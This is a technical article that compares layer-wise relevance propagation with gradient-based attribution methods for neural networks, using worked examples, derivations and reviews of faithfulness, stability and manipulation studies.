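# Do propagation-based explanations such as LRP outperform gradient methods on complex networks? The evidence and how to test it

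## What gradient methods and LRP compute, and what is claimed for LRP

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into output scores, such as the evidence that the photograph shows a horse. An attribution gives each input feature or internal component a number for how much it contributed to one of those scores. For an image, these numbers can be drawn as a heatmap. Engineers use attributions to check what a trained model relies on and to find faults in its training data, and scientists use them to learn which genes or brain regions carry the information used for a prediction.

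Gradient methods score each input feature using the ordinary derivative of the output with respect to that feature. Propagation methods pass the output score itself backward through the network, layer by layer, under rules that differ from the derivative. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known propagation method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP's developers claim that it explains deep, complex networks better than gradient methods do.

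The differences between the methods already show up in a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;0.5\,x_1+x_2),\qquad f=h_1+h_2$$

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, known as ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Most of the image networks in this literature use it. For the input (2, 1), the hidden neurons take the values 1 and 2, and the output is 3. The second input lowers $h_1$ and raises $h_2$ by the same amount, which causes nearly all the disagreement below.

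### Gradient methods

The plain gradient consists of the partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the input. Both hidden neurons are active, so the slope is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for $x_1$ and −1 + 1 = 0 for $x_2$, and the gradient is (1.5, 0). Older papers call this sensitivity analysis and often square the derivatives or take their absolute values. The scores measure how much the output would change if the input changed slightly, not how much each feature contributed to the output's value. In a linear model $f=\sum_i w_i x_i$, the gradient for feature $i$ is $w_i$ for every input, even one where that feature is absent.

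Gradient×Input deals with that by multiplying each derivative by the value of its feature:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In the linear model this gives $w_i x_i$, the feature's own term in the sum, which few people would dispute as an attribution. In the small network it gives (3, 0).

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

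With noise of standard deviation σ = 1, $x_1$ falls below $x_2$ in about 24% of the copies, which switches $h_1$ off. In most of those copies only the positive effect of $x_2$ remains, so the average slope for $x_2$ rises from 0 to 0.20, while the average slope for $x_1$ drops to 1.24. Averaging smooths out kinks in the function but requires one gradient computation per copy.

Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline input $\tilde{x}$, often all zeros, and adds up the gradient along the straight line from there to the actual input:

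$$R_i=(x_i-\tilde{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\tilde{x}+t\,(x-\tilde{x})\big)\,dt$$

The scores sum to $f(x)-f(\tilde{x})$. With a baseline of zero, the small network again gives (3, 0), because it has no bias terms (constants added inside a neuron), so its gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the input. Changing the baseline to (0, 1) changes the scores to (2, 0). Software approximates the integral by summing over points on the line, with one gradient computed per point.

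Grad-CAM, common in image work, uses averaged gradients to weight the feature maps of a late convolutional layer (one that scans the image with small filters). It produces a coarse map of regions instead of a score for each pixel.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP first runs an ordinary forward pass. It then sets the output neuron's relevance to the output score and uses a propagation rule to split each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, down to the input features. The relevance of a neuron or feature is therefore its share of the output score. The guiding principle is conservation, which means the relevance in every layer should add up to the same total.

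Conservation alone does not determine how LRP distributes relevance, so an explanation depends largely on the choice of propagation rule. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many different algorithms can satisfy, and they gave an example to show that conservation is not enough. The example divides a linear classifier's score among the features in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The relevances sum to the score, but every feature receives the sign of the prediction, including those that counted against it.

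Write $a_j$ for the activation of neuron $j$ in the lower layer, $w_{jk}$ for its weight into neuron $k$ above, and $R_k$ for the relevance that $k$ has already received. LRP-0, the basic rule, splits $R_k$ in proportion to what each lower neuron contributed in the forward pass:

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{l} a_l w_{lk}}\,R_k$$

In the small network, the output's relevance of 3 splits into 1 for $h_1$ and 2 for $h_2$. Neuron $h_1$ received 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, so its relevance of 1 splits into 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. Neuron $h_2$ received 1 from each input, so it passes 1 back to each. The totals are 3 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. They match Gradient×Input, as they do in every ReLU network without bias terms.

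The denominator causes trouble when it comes close to zero, since the shares can then become enormous. LRP-ε adds a small constant of the same sign:

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{l} a_l w_{lk}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\sum_{l} a_l w_{lk}\right)}\,R_k$$

The constant ε absorbs some of the relevance, most of all at neurons whose inputs nearly cancel. For example, with ε = 1 between the hidden neurons and the inputs, the scores become (1.67, 0.17), so 1.17 of the original 3 is lost. With a small ε, the scores stay close to those of LRP-0.

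LRP-γ favours positive contributions. Writing $w^+$ for the positive part of a weight, the rule is

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk}+\gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{l} a_l\,(w_{lk}+\gamma w_{lk}^+)}\,R_k$$

Setting γ = 1 doubles every positive weight. The contributions to $h_1$ become 4 and −1, which splits its relevance into 1.33 and −0.33, while the relevance of $h_2$ still splits evenly. The result is (2.33, 0.67).

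As γ grows without limit the negative weights drop out altogether, which leaves the z+ rule:

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{l} a_l w_{lk}^+}\,R_k$$

Now all the relevance of $h_1$ goes to $x_1$, and the scores are (2, 1). The rule also has the name α1β0, because it is one setting of a more general rule that weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β. (In the original paper α and β add up to 1; later papers flip the sign of β and require α − β = 1. At α = 1, β = 0 the two conventions agree.)

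Comparisons often include two related methods. DeepLIFT propagates the difference between each neuron's activation on the actual input and its activation on a reference input. Guided Backpropagation runs the ordinary backward pass for gradients but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU.

People who use LRP on large networks rarely apply the same rule to every layer. For image classifiers, Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, advise using LRP-0 only at the top, LRP-ε in the upper layers, LRP-γ or an α–β rule in the lower convolutional layers, and a special rule for the pixels, which unlike ReLU activations can take negative values. A result for "LRP" is therefore a result for one combination of rules. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which compares attribution methods for the earth sciences, calls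 the rule for each layer "a design choice that should be justified".

### Eight answers for one network

Two other methods need only the network's inputs and outputs. Occlusion sets one input to zero and records how far the output falls. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output from 3 to 1, and setting $x_2$ to zero leaves it at 3, so the scores are (2, 0). Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the effect of adding a feature over every order in which the features can be added. Adding $x_2$ first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second leaves the output at 3, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The same calculation gives 2.5 for $x_1$.

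| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 1.24 | 0.20 | 1.44 |
| Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients from zero, LRP-0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 in the lower layer | 1.67 | 0.17 | 1.83 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 2.33 | 0.67 | 3 |
| z+ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Occlusion (one input set to zero) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

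Every row is arithmetically correct and the network is fully known, but the score of $x_2$ still depends on the method. It is 0 if "contribution" means how much the output falls when the feature alone is removed, and 0.5 if it means the feature's average effect across all orders in which features can be added. The z+ rule returns 1 because it counts the support that $x_2$ gives to $h_2$ and ignores its negative effect on $h_1$. Under LRP-γ the score is 2γ/(1 + 2γ), so an analyst can obtain any value from 0 to just under 1 by choosing γ, and conservation holds for every choice.

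Attribution methods disagree because networks are nonlinear. *Toward Interpretable Machine Learning* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020), a long review by several of LRP's developers, shows that for a linear model without a constant term, occlusion, Integrated Gradients from zero, LRP-0 and Shapley values all give $w_i x_i$. Once a ReLU can switch off, these methods give different scores, and "the right attribution" has no meaning until a definition is chosen. Shapley values are the strongest candidate for a neutral standard because they are the only scores that satisfy a short list of fairness axioms. But they still depend on what counts as a missing feature (zero, here), and computing them exactly takes a number of evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of features.

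### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness, the field's term for an attribution's correctness, is how well the attribution reflects what the network used to reach its output. Samek and colleagues hold that an attribution must be faithful to count as an explanation, and derive from this the most common kind of test, in which disturbing the features with high scores should damage the prediction. Plausibility is how convincing an attribution looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

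A well-known case shows how the two come apart. One of the best classifiers in the PASCAL VOC image recognition competition was good at recognising horses partly because many of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. For almost a decade nobody had noticed. Suppose someone draws two heatmaps for such a photograph, one covering the horse's head and legs and the other covering the tag. Most viewers would pick the horse. To the extent that the classifier responded to the tag, they would be wrong, and the heatmap that looks broken is the useful one. (Checking this doesn't require trusting any heatmap. One can paste the tag onto a picture of something else and see whether the horse score goes up.)

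LRP deserves credit for heatmaps that helped to expose the tag, but plausibility also influences the choice of rules. The Samek and colleagues review describes a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. With LRP-ε in every layer, the heatmap alternated rapidly between positive and negative and was hard to read. A different combination of rules gave a clear heatmap, in which baldness counted as evidence both for infancy and for being over sixty. The review recommends trying different parameters, which is sensible advice for getting a readable picture, but choosing a rule because its output is easy to read selects for plausibility. The rapid alternation might have been an artefact of the rule or an accurate picture of a function that changes abruptly, and inspecting the heatmap more closely can't determine which.

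Samek and colleagues trained a network to answer written questions about images of simple shapes and listed the words that each method most often ranked highest. For questions about how many objects there were, Gradient×Input picked "things", "objects" and "the", while LRP picked "many", "how" and "what". They count this in LRP's favour. They may be right, but they assume that the network relies on the same words a person would, and attribution methods are meant to help test assumptions like this.

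### The claim and its parts

The original argument against gradients was narrower than later ones. Bach and colleagues wanted to explain why a classifier's score differed from zero, where the classifier is most uncertain. The derivative at the input gives the local slope, which need not point towards any nearby input with a score of zero. They concluded that derivatives at that point "are not useful for achieving our aim". This conclusion concerns the purpose of their method, and they did not support it by comparing the performance of the two methods.

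On handwritten digits, inverting the pixels with the highest relevance lowered the score for the correct digit much faster than inverting pixels with relevance near zero. This was the first use of pixel flipping, but it did not include a gradient method for comparison. The paper rightly declined to grade heatmaps by how well they covered the digit, because blank space can also be evidence. The space to the left of a 3 is evidence that it isn't an 8, and filling in the blank pixels with the highest scores turned 3s into 8s. The paper ends by saying that it was unclear how to judge a heatmap's quality beyond looking at it.

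A year later, *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) claimed that LRP was better than sensitivity analysis, whose explanations "are much noisier than the ones computed with LRP". In its example, a photograph of a scooter, the derivatives highlighted the empty street. The paper also claimed that LRP was quantitatively better, based on a removal test with photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. Both comparisons were with the plain gradient, which is the weakest gradient method for this purpose because it ignores whether a feature is present.

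Montavon, Binder and colleagues next claimed that LRP "scales to potentially highly complex deep neural networks", in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the 2019 chapter that introduced LRP-γ. Samek and colleagues use the strongest wording in the chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks. They write that methods relying on gradients "will systematically produce noisy explanations", while propagation methods "do not have the problem of gradient shattering". Gradient shattering is the tendency of gradients in deep networks to vary like noise between nearby inputs. The 2020 review illustrates it with consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, across which the network's barbell score changes smoothly while its gradient changes erratically.

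Recent papers still make this claim. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) makes a mild version of it, saying that the two families capture complementary things but that gradient attribution "ignores the global flow of information through the network". *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) studies networks trained on gene activity in individual cells. LRP scored highest for faithfulness on every architecture tested, ahead of methods including Gradient×Input, so the researchers made it their main method.

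The claim that LRP explains complex networks better is too vague to test as stated, because it combines at least four assertions, some of which could be true and others false.

One claim for LRP is that its heatmaps are less noisy. In their review, Samek and colleagues measured this roughly by saving heatmaps as compressed image files, reasoning that a file with less information is easier for a person to take in. For VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, the average file took 5,795 bytes with Integrated Gradients, 1,828 with LRP and 698 with occlusion. File size is fine as evidence of tidiness but has no bearing on faithfulness, since a blank heatmap would compress better than any of these.

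Another claim is that LRP is more faithful than gradient methods, but this depends heavily on which LRP rule is compared with which gradient method. LRP-0 can't beat Gradient×Input on networks where the two are identical, and Samek and colleagues themselves warn that LRP-0 becomes noisy as networks get more complex and deeper. Any advantage must then come from the rules that depart from the derivative. The claim is therefore that departing from it in those particular ways brings the scores closer to what the network did, which needs its own evidence.

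The claim about speed is the easiest to check. In the review by Samek and colleagues, LRP produced 204 explanations per second on VGG-16 and Integrated Gradients produced 5.8. On ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, the figures were 189 and 8.7. Integrated Gradients evaluated the network 25 times per image, with five steps from each of five starting points, and fewer steps would have narrowed the gap. The timing left out the plain gradient and Gradient×Input, which, like LRP, need only a single backward pass. LRP is therefore much faster than methods that average gradients, but it has no such advantage over methods that use a single gradient. It also takes more work to set up than those methods, because someone has to choose and program a rule for every type of layer.

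Finally, the shattering argument implies that LRP's advantage should grow with depth, because in the worst case the number of jumps in a ReLU network's gradient grows exponentially with the number of layers, whereas LRP handles one layer at a time. The review's own results don't show this pattern. From VGG-16 to the deeper ResNet-50, the average LRP file grew by 60%, to 2,928 bytes, while the average Integrated Gradients file grew by only 3%, so LRP's lead in tidiness, measured by file size, shrank from a factor of 3.2 to 2.0. LRP also did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50 in the review's pixel-flipping test. Samek and colleagues attribute that to architecture, since VGG-16 shrinks its feature maps with standard pooling layers, which suit relevance propagation better than the strided convolutions (filters that skip positions) in ResNet-50. They may well be right, but then comparing two networks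 that differ in so much else can't isolate the effect of depth. A real test would have to add layers while keeping the rest of the design fixed.

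## Mathematical analysis and the stability it predicts

The mathematical argument for LRP begins with a finding about why very deep residual networks train much better than plain networks of the same depth. Residual networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Engineers had already largely dealt with gradients that vanish or explode, so Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) looked for another explanation in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They found that the gradients of a plain ReLU network look more like white noise as depth increases, and that skip connections greatly reduce this effect.

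According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021), the later version of a long review by LRP's developers, an attribution based on a shattered gradient inherits its noise. That is true, but a noisy gradient can still be correct. The function $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of $x$, while its slope swings between −9 and 11. The slope at $x=5$ describes what a tiny change in $x$ would do, but it doesn't help explain why the output is about 5. LRP is meant to explain the output's value, so the noise is a nuisance for that purpose.

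The argument is weaker for residual networks such as ResNet-50 and the transformers behind language models, because their skip connections make depth alone a poor guide to how badly their gradients shatter. This may partly explain why LRP's lead in tidiness was smaller on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16. But if so, the Integrated Gradients heatmaps should have been tidier on ResNet-50, and they weren't, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

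### LRP as a smoothed chain rule

To see how LRP smooths, write a neuron's relevance as its activation times a factor, $R_j=a_jc_j$, and let $z_k=\sum_l a_lw_{lk}$ be the total input to neuron $k$. For the gradient, $c_j$ is the derivative of the output with respect to $a_j$, and the chain rule computes it layer by layer:

$$c_j=\sum_k w_{jk}\;\mathbf{1}[z_k>0]\;c_k$$

The middle term is a switch, equal to 1 if neuron $k$ is on and 0 if it is off. Samek and colleagues show that LRP-γ follows the same recursion with two alterations:

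$$c_j=\sum_k (w_{jk}+\gamma w_{jk}^+)\;\frac{\max(0,z_k)}{\sum_l a_l\,(w_{lk}+\gamma w_{lk}^+)}\;c_k$$

LRP-γ gives positive weights more influence and replaces the ReLU gradient's on/off step with a factor that falls gradually to zero as the neuron's input does. Unlike SmoothGrad, it does this smoothing in a single backward pass.

The small network from the previous section shows the effect. With $x_1$ fixed at 2, $h_1$ switches off as $x_2$ rises past 2, but the output barely changes, going from 3.00 at $x_2=1.99$ to 3.01 at $x_2=2.01$.

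| Method | Scores at $x_2=1.99$ | Scores at $x_2=2.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input, LRP-0 | (3, 0) | (1, 2.01) |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (1.02, 1.98) | (1, 2.01) |
| z+ | (1.01, 1.99) | (1, 2.01) |

*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* proves in general that when a ReLU switches on, LRP-0 scores jump, however small the change in the input, while z+ scores stay continuous. The size of the jump depends on how large the cancelling contributions inside the neuron are. Max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several values, are an exception, because scores from any of the rules can jump when a different value becomes the largest.

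The same paper includes a test on VGG-16. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001, added to 40 photographs, flipped 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs and changed which input was largest in 2,785 max-pooling windows. The LRP-0 heatmap changed by a median of 1.5%, and the heatmaps of z+ and two α–β variants changed by 0.06% to 0.11%. All of these changes are too small to see, but the LRP-0 change was at least 13 times as large as the others, which is the pattern the proof predicts.

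### Why LRP-0 offers no advantage

The proof that LRP-0 matches Gradient×Input on ReLU networks takes only a few lines. Suppose that every neuron in some layer satisfies $R_k=a_k\,\partial f/\partial a_k$. The output neuron does, since its relevance is $f$ and the derivative of $f$ with respect to itself is 1. An active ReLU has $a_k=z_k$, which cancels the denominator of the LRP-0 rule:

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k=a_j\sum_{k:\,z_k>0}w_{jk}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}=a_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

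An inactive neuron has zero relevance, and the derivative through it is also zero, so the property holds for the layer below. Repeating this argument layer by layer gives $R_i=x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the input.

LRP-0 therefore shatters exactly as much as the gradient does. In the same derivation for LRP-ε, the switch becomes $z_k/(z_k+\varepsilon)$, which reduces the contribution of weakly active neurons and leaves that of strongly active ones almost unchanged. So on a ReLU network, any advantage LRP has over Gradient×Input comes from this reduction or from favouring positive weights. It can't come from conservation or from working layer by layer, the two features that introductions to LRP tend to stress, because Gradient×Input also has both on these networks.

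The equivalence still holds if the rule treats each bias as one more input to its neuron, but the biases then receive a share of the relevance. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* reports that this share was 92% for LRP-0 and 16% for z+ on VGG-16. The pixel scores of Gradient×Input therefore added up to only 8% of the output they were supposed to explain.

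The equivalence also depends on ReLU. Many newer networks use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU for which $a_k/z_k$ does not equal the slope. On one of them, ConvNeXt-Tiny, the rank correlation between LRP-0 and Gradient×Input was only 0.12. Part of the difference came from layer normalization, which rescales activations by their standard deviation. LRP-0 treated the standard deviation as a constant, whereas the gradient accounts for changes in it. Because the two methods differ on such networks, only testing can show which is more faithful.

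### Conservation, continuity and implementation invariance

Theorists have also compared the two families by listing properties that any attribution should have, including conservation, continuity and implementation invariance. Continuity requires that two nearly equal inputs get nearly equal scores if their outputs are also nearly equal. Implementation invariance requires that networks computing the same function get the same scores.

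| Method | Input scores add up to the output | Continuous where a ReLU switches | Same scores for the same function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | no | no | yes |
| SmoothGrad | no | yes | yes |
| Gradient×Input, LRP-0 (ReLU networks) | only without biases | no | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | yes, relative to the baseline | not from zero in a network without biases | yes |
| LRP-γ, z+ | only without biases | yes | no |

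No method in the table passes every test. SmoothGrad matters most here because it achieves continuity without giving up implementation invariance. Continuity is therefore a reason to prefer methods that smooth, whether or not they use propagation. LRP's advantage over other smoothing methods is that it needs less computation.

Conservation can also fail in ways that are easy to miss. The α–β rules assume that every neuron receives both positive and negative contributions. With α = 2, a neuron that receives only positive ones usually passes on twice the relevance it was given, and in a worked example in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* an output of 6 turned into input scores totalling 18. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, z+ lost a median of 45% of the output at skip connections where both incoming contributions were negative, which left the rule nothing to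 distribute relevance to. (Attention and normalization layers cause further losses in transformers.)

Implementation invariance became an axiom with *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), in which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients and faulted LRP for violating it. Derivatives satisfy it automatically, since they depend only on the function. LRP's rules depend on the individual weights, and two tiny networks are enough to show the consequence:

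$$\text{A:}\;\; f=\max(0,x_1)\qquad\quad \text{B:}\;\; f=\max\big(0,\;\max(0,x_1+x_2)-\max(0,x_2)\big)$$

For non-negative inputs, such as pixel intensities, both networks output $x_1$. At the input (2, 1), Gradient×Input gives (2, 0) for both. The z+ rule gives (2, 0) for network A but (1.33, 0.67) for network B, so a third of the credit in B goes to $x_2$, which does not affect the output. LRP-γ with γ = 1 gives (1.6, 0.4) for B.

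A defender of LRP can answer that network B does process $x_2$, and that an explanation should describe a network's workings and not just the function it computes. That aim is reasonable, but z+ doesn't achieve it here, because network B adds $x_2$ and then subtracts it, and the z+ scores reflect only the addition.

LRP does pass a weaker version of the test. Multiplying a hidden neuron's activation by 9 and dividing its outgoing weights by 9 leaves the z+ scores unchanged, because the rule normalizes at each neuron. But Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, list among the usual assumptions of LRP that the user has merged batch normalization layers, which rescale activations, into the neighbouring layers. Merging them doesn't change the function the network computes, but skipping this step may change the heatmap.

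### Deep Taylor decomposition and its critique

LRP's developers needed a reason to prefer LRP-γ or z+ to LRP-0, and they found one in Taylor's theorem. Near a point $\tilde{x}$ where $f(\tilde{x})=0$, known as a root point, a smooth function is approximately

$$f(x)\approx\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x})\,(x_i-\tilde{x}_i)$$

and each term of the sum can serve as a feature's score. For a whole deep network, a good root point is hard to find. Samek and colleagues point out that the search can end at an adversarial example, an image that looks the same as the original but gets a completely different output. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this search by expanding one neuron at a time. It approximates the relevance of neuron $k$ as $a_kc_k$, treats $c_k$ as a constant, picks a root point for the neuron in the layer below, and hands each term of the expansion to the corresponding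 input.

The choice of root point then determines the rule. The neuron $h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ from the small network has a relevance of 1 at the input (2, 1), and any point with $x_1=x_2$ can serve as its root.

| Root point | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | −1 | LRP-0 |
| (0.67, 0.67) | 1.33 | −0.33 | LRP-γ, γ = 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | z+ |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | nearest root |

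This unifies the rules elegantly and offers an argument against LRP-0, whose root point lies furthest from the input. But if closeness were the criterion, the last row would be best, even though it gives $x_2$ positive credit for a neuron that $x_2$ suppresses. It does so because $x_2$ is 1.5 at the nearest root and 1 at the actual input, and the drop counts as support. All four rows are valid decompositions of the same neuron, yet their scores for $x_2$ range from −1 to 0.5.

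Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of the Deep Taylor Decomposition*, showed that the trouble gets worse when the procedure runs through several layers. Suppose the first expansion gives neuron $k$ the relevance

$$R_k=\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}\,(a_k-\tilde{a}_k)$$

To continue downward, the method has to differentiate $R_k$ with respect to the activations in the layer below. If the root $\tilde{a}_k$ stays put when those activations change slightly, it drops out of the derivative, and the ordinary chain rule gives

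$$R_j=\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}\,(a_j-\tilde{a}_j)$$

The same happens at every layer, so the root point at the input is the only one that affects the result. If that root point is zero, the procedure is equivalent to Gradient×Input.

If the root moves with the activations, its derivative also enters the result. The theory doesn't restrict how the root may move, so an analyst can pick root points that justify any heatmap. The roots behind LRP-γ and z+ do move. In the table, for example, the z+ root (1, 1) would become (1.2, 1.2) if $x_2$ rose to 1.2. Treating $c_k$ as a constant ignores this dependence. Sixt and Landgraf also found that, in practice, the roots lay outside the region around the input where the network is linear, so the expansion used slopes from a different piece of the function.

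This removes the derivation that was supposed to guarantee good attributions from LRP-γ, so the rules have to be judged by how well they perform. It does not show that the attributions are bad. A newer foundation also lacks such a guarantee. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* derives each classical LRP rule as the unique solution to an optimization problem, but only after the analyst has chosen a "reference", which amounts to choosing the rule. The paper states that its theorem neither picks out one reference nor guarantees that the result is faithful.

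### An impossibility theorem and the methods it covers

Gradient methods also have a theoretical problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, any attribution method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline. It is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of models equal the weighted sum of its scores for each model. The result applies to common uses of attributions, such as inferring how the output responds to small changes near an input or identifying spurious features that a model relies on.

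Completeness can make a feature's score misleading, as functions of a single feature show. Let $a(t)=t/2$, and let $b(t)$ rise from 0 to 2 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1 and then fall with a slope of −1. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline $t=0$ and 1 at $t=2$. A complete method must therefore give the feature a score of 1 at $t=2$ in both cases, although raising $t$ further would increase $a$ and decrease $b$, so the direction of the effect cannot be inferred from the score. The problem extends by linearity to models with many features that are sums of such functions.

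Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are complete and linear, so the theorem covers them. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or occlusion, which are linear but not complete. Gradient×Input is also linear but isn't complete when the network has biases. That helps here, because it gives 1 for $a$ and −2 for $b$, which correctly tells them apart.

The theorem doesn't cover LRP-γ and z+ either, in their case because they aren't linear. Network B above is the difference between two smaller networks, $\max(0,x_1+x_2)$ and $\max(0,x_2)$. At the input (2, 1), z+ gives (2, 1) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. Subtracting these gives (2, 0), but z+ applied to the whole network gave (1.33, 0.67).

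This exemption matters little, because with only one feature, conservation alone gives LRP the same blind spot. If $b$ is built from ReLUs as $\max(0,\,2h_1-3h_2)$, with $h_1=\max(0,t)$ and $h_2=\max(0,t-1)$, z+ gives the feature a score of 1, just as it does for $a$. Based on their theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question first, because evaluating the model repeatedly will then often answer it better than a complex attribution method. This advice applies to both families. For $a$ and $b$, running the model at $t=1.99$ and $t=2.01$ shows whether each output rises or falls near $t=2$.

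*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a computer-checked formalization, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models can rely on different features. If one model uses the left half of a symmetrical pattern and another uses the right half, a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them. The result holds for any kind of model and any attribution method, so switching from gradients to LRP does not avoid it.

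### Heatmaps under noise

The analysis so far predicts that LRP rules with dimmed switches will give steadier heatmaps than gradients do. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) measured heatmap stability on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They added random noise to all 10,000 test images, weak enough that accuracy dropped only mildly, and computed the correlation between each image's heatmaps before and after. Their version of LRP used z+ in every layer except the lowest. They repeated the test on a second network trained to have less curvature, meaning that its slopes change more slowly from one input to the next.

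| Method | Original network | Low-curvature network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The results fit the prediction well. LRP was the most stable method on both networks, by a wide margin on the original one. The scoring probably didn't favour LRP, since the researchers compared absolute values, which hides the sign changes that gradient heatmaps are prone to. However, the comparison omits SmoothGrad, an obvious rival designed to reduce this kind of noise. The network also had only six layers with weights, so the experiment can't show whether LRP's lead grows with depth.

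The right-hand column deserves as much attention as the left. Dombrowski and colleagues derived a bound on how much a gradient can change between an input $x$ and a perturbed input $x'$:

$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x')\|\le H\cdot L$$

Here $H$ is the largest curvature of the network, measured by its matrix of second derivatives, and $L$ is the length of the path between the two inputs. They then reduced the curvature in three ways: by keeping the weights small, by replacing ReLU with a smooth version, and by penalizing curvature directly during training. LRP's lead over the plain gradient shrank from 0.59 to 0.25, and accuracy rose from 85.8% to 88.2%, mostly because of the smaller weights. Much of the instability that people blame on gradient methods therefore comes from the network, and anyone who can retrain the network can remove a good part of it.

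### Deliberate manipulation

Random noise is a milder test than a perturbation chosen by an attacker. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), by Dombrowski and colleagues (largely the same group), describes how to search for a small change to an image that pushes its heatmap towards any chosen target. The resulting heatmap closely reproduces the target, although the image looks the same to a person and all class scores stay about the same. The attack worked on LRP as well as on gradient methods. Averaging over noisy copies of the image makes the attack harder but does not rule it out.

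This doesn't contradict LRP's continuity, because a continuous function can still be very steep. The attack searches for the direction in which the heatmap changes fastest. Random noise almost never points that way in an image with thousands of pixels, so a correlation of 0.91 under random noise is compatible with complete failure under attack.

An attacker can also alter the network instead of the image, changing its heatmaps as they choose while keeping its outputs on realistic data the same. Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of a lender who hides that a credit model uses a discriminatory feature. A heatmap from a vulnerable method is therefore weak evidence for an auditor who doesn't trust the model's owner.

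### Certified attributions and averaged heatmaps

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a guarantee in place of an experiment. Their procedure marks each pixel as important if its score is among the top K% and as unimportant otherwise, repeats this for many noisy copies of the image, and lets the copies vote. If a pixel gets the same label with a probability above a threshold τ, then no perturbation smaller than

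$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

can change its label, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Otherwise the procedure abstains. They applied it to 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, including a 152-layer residual network and a transformer. LRP and RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image and records the outputs, struck the best balance between certified stability, localization and faithfulness.

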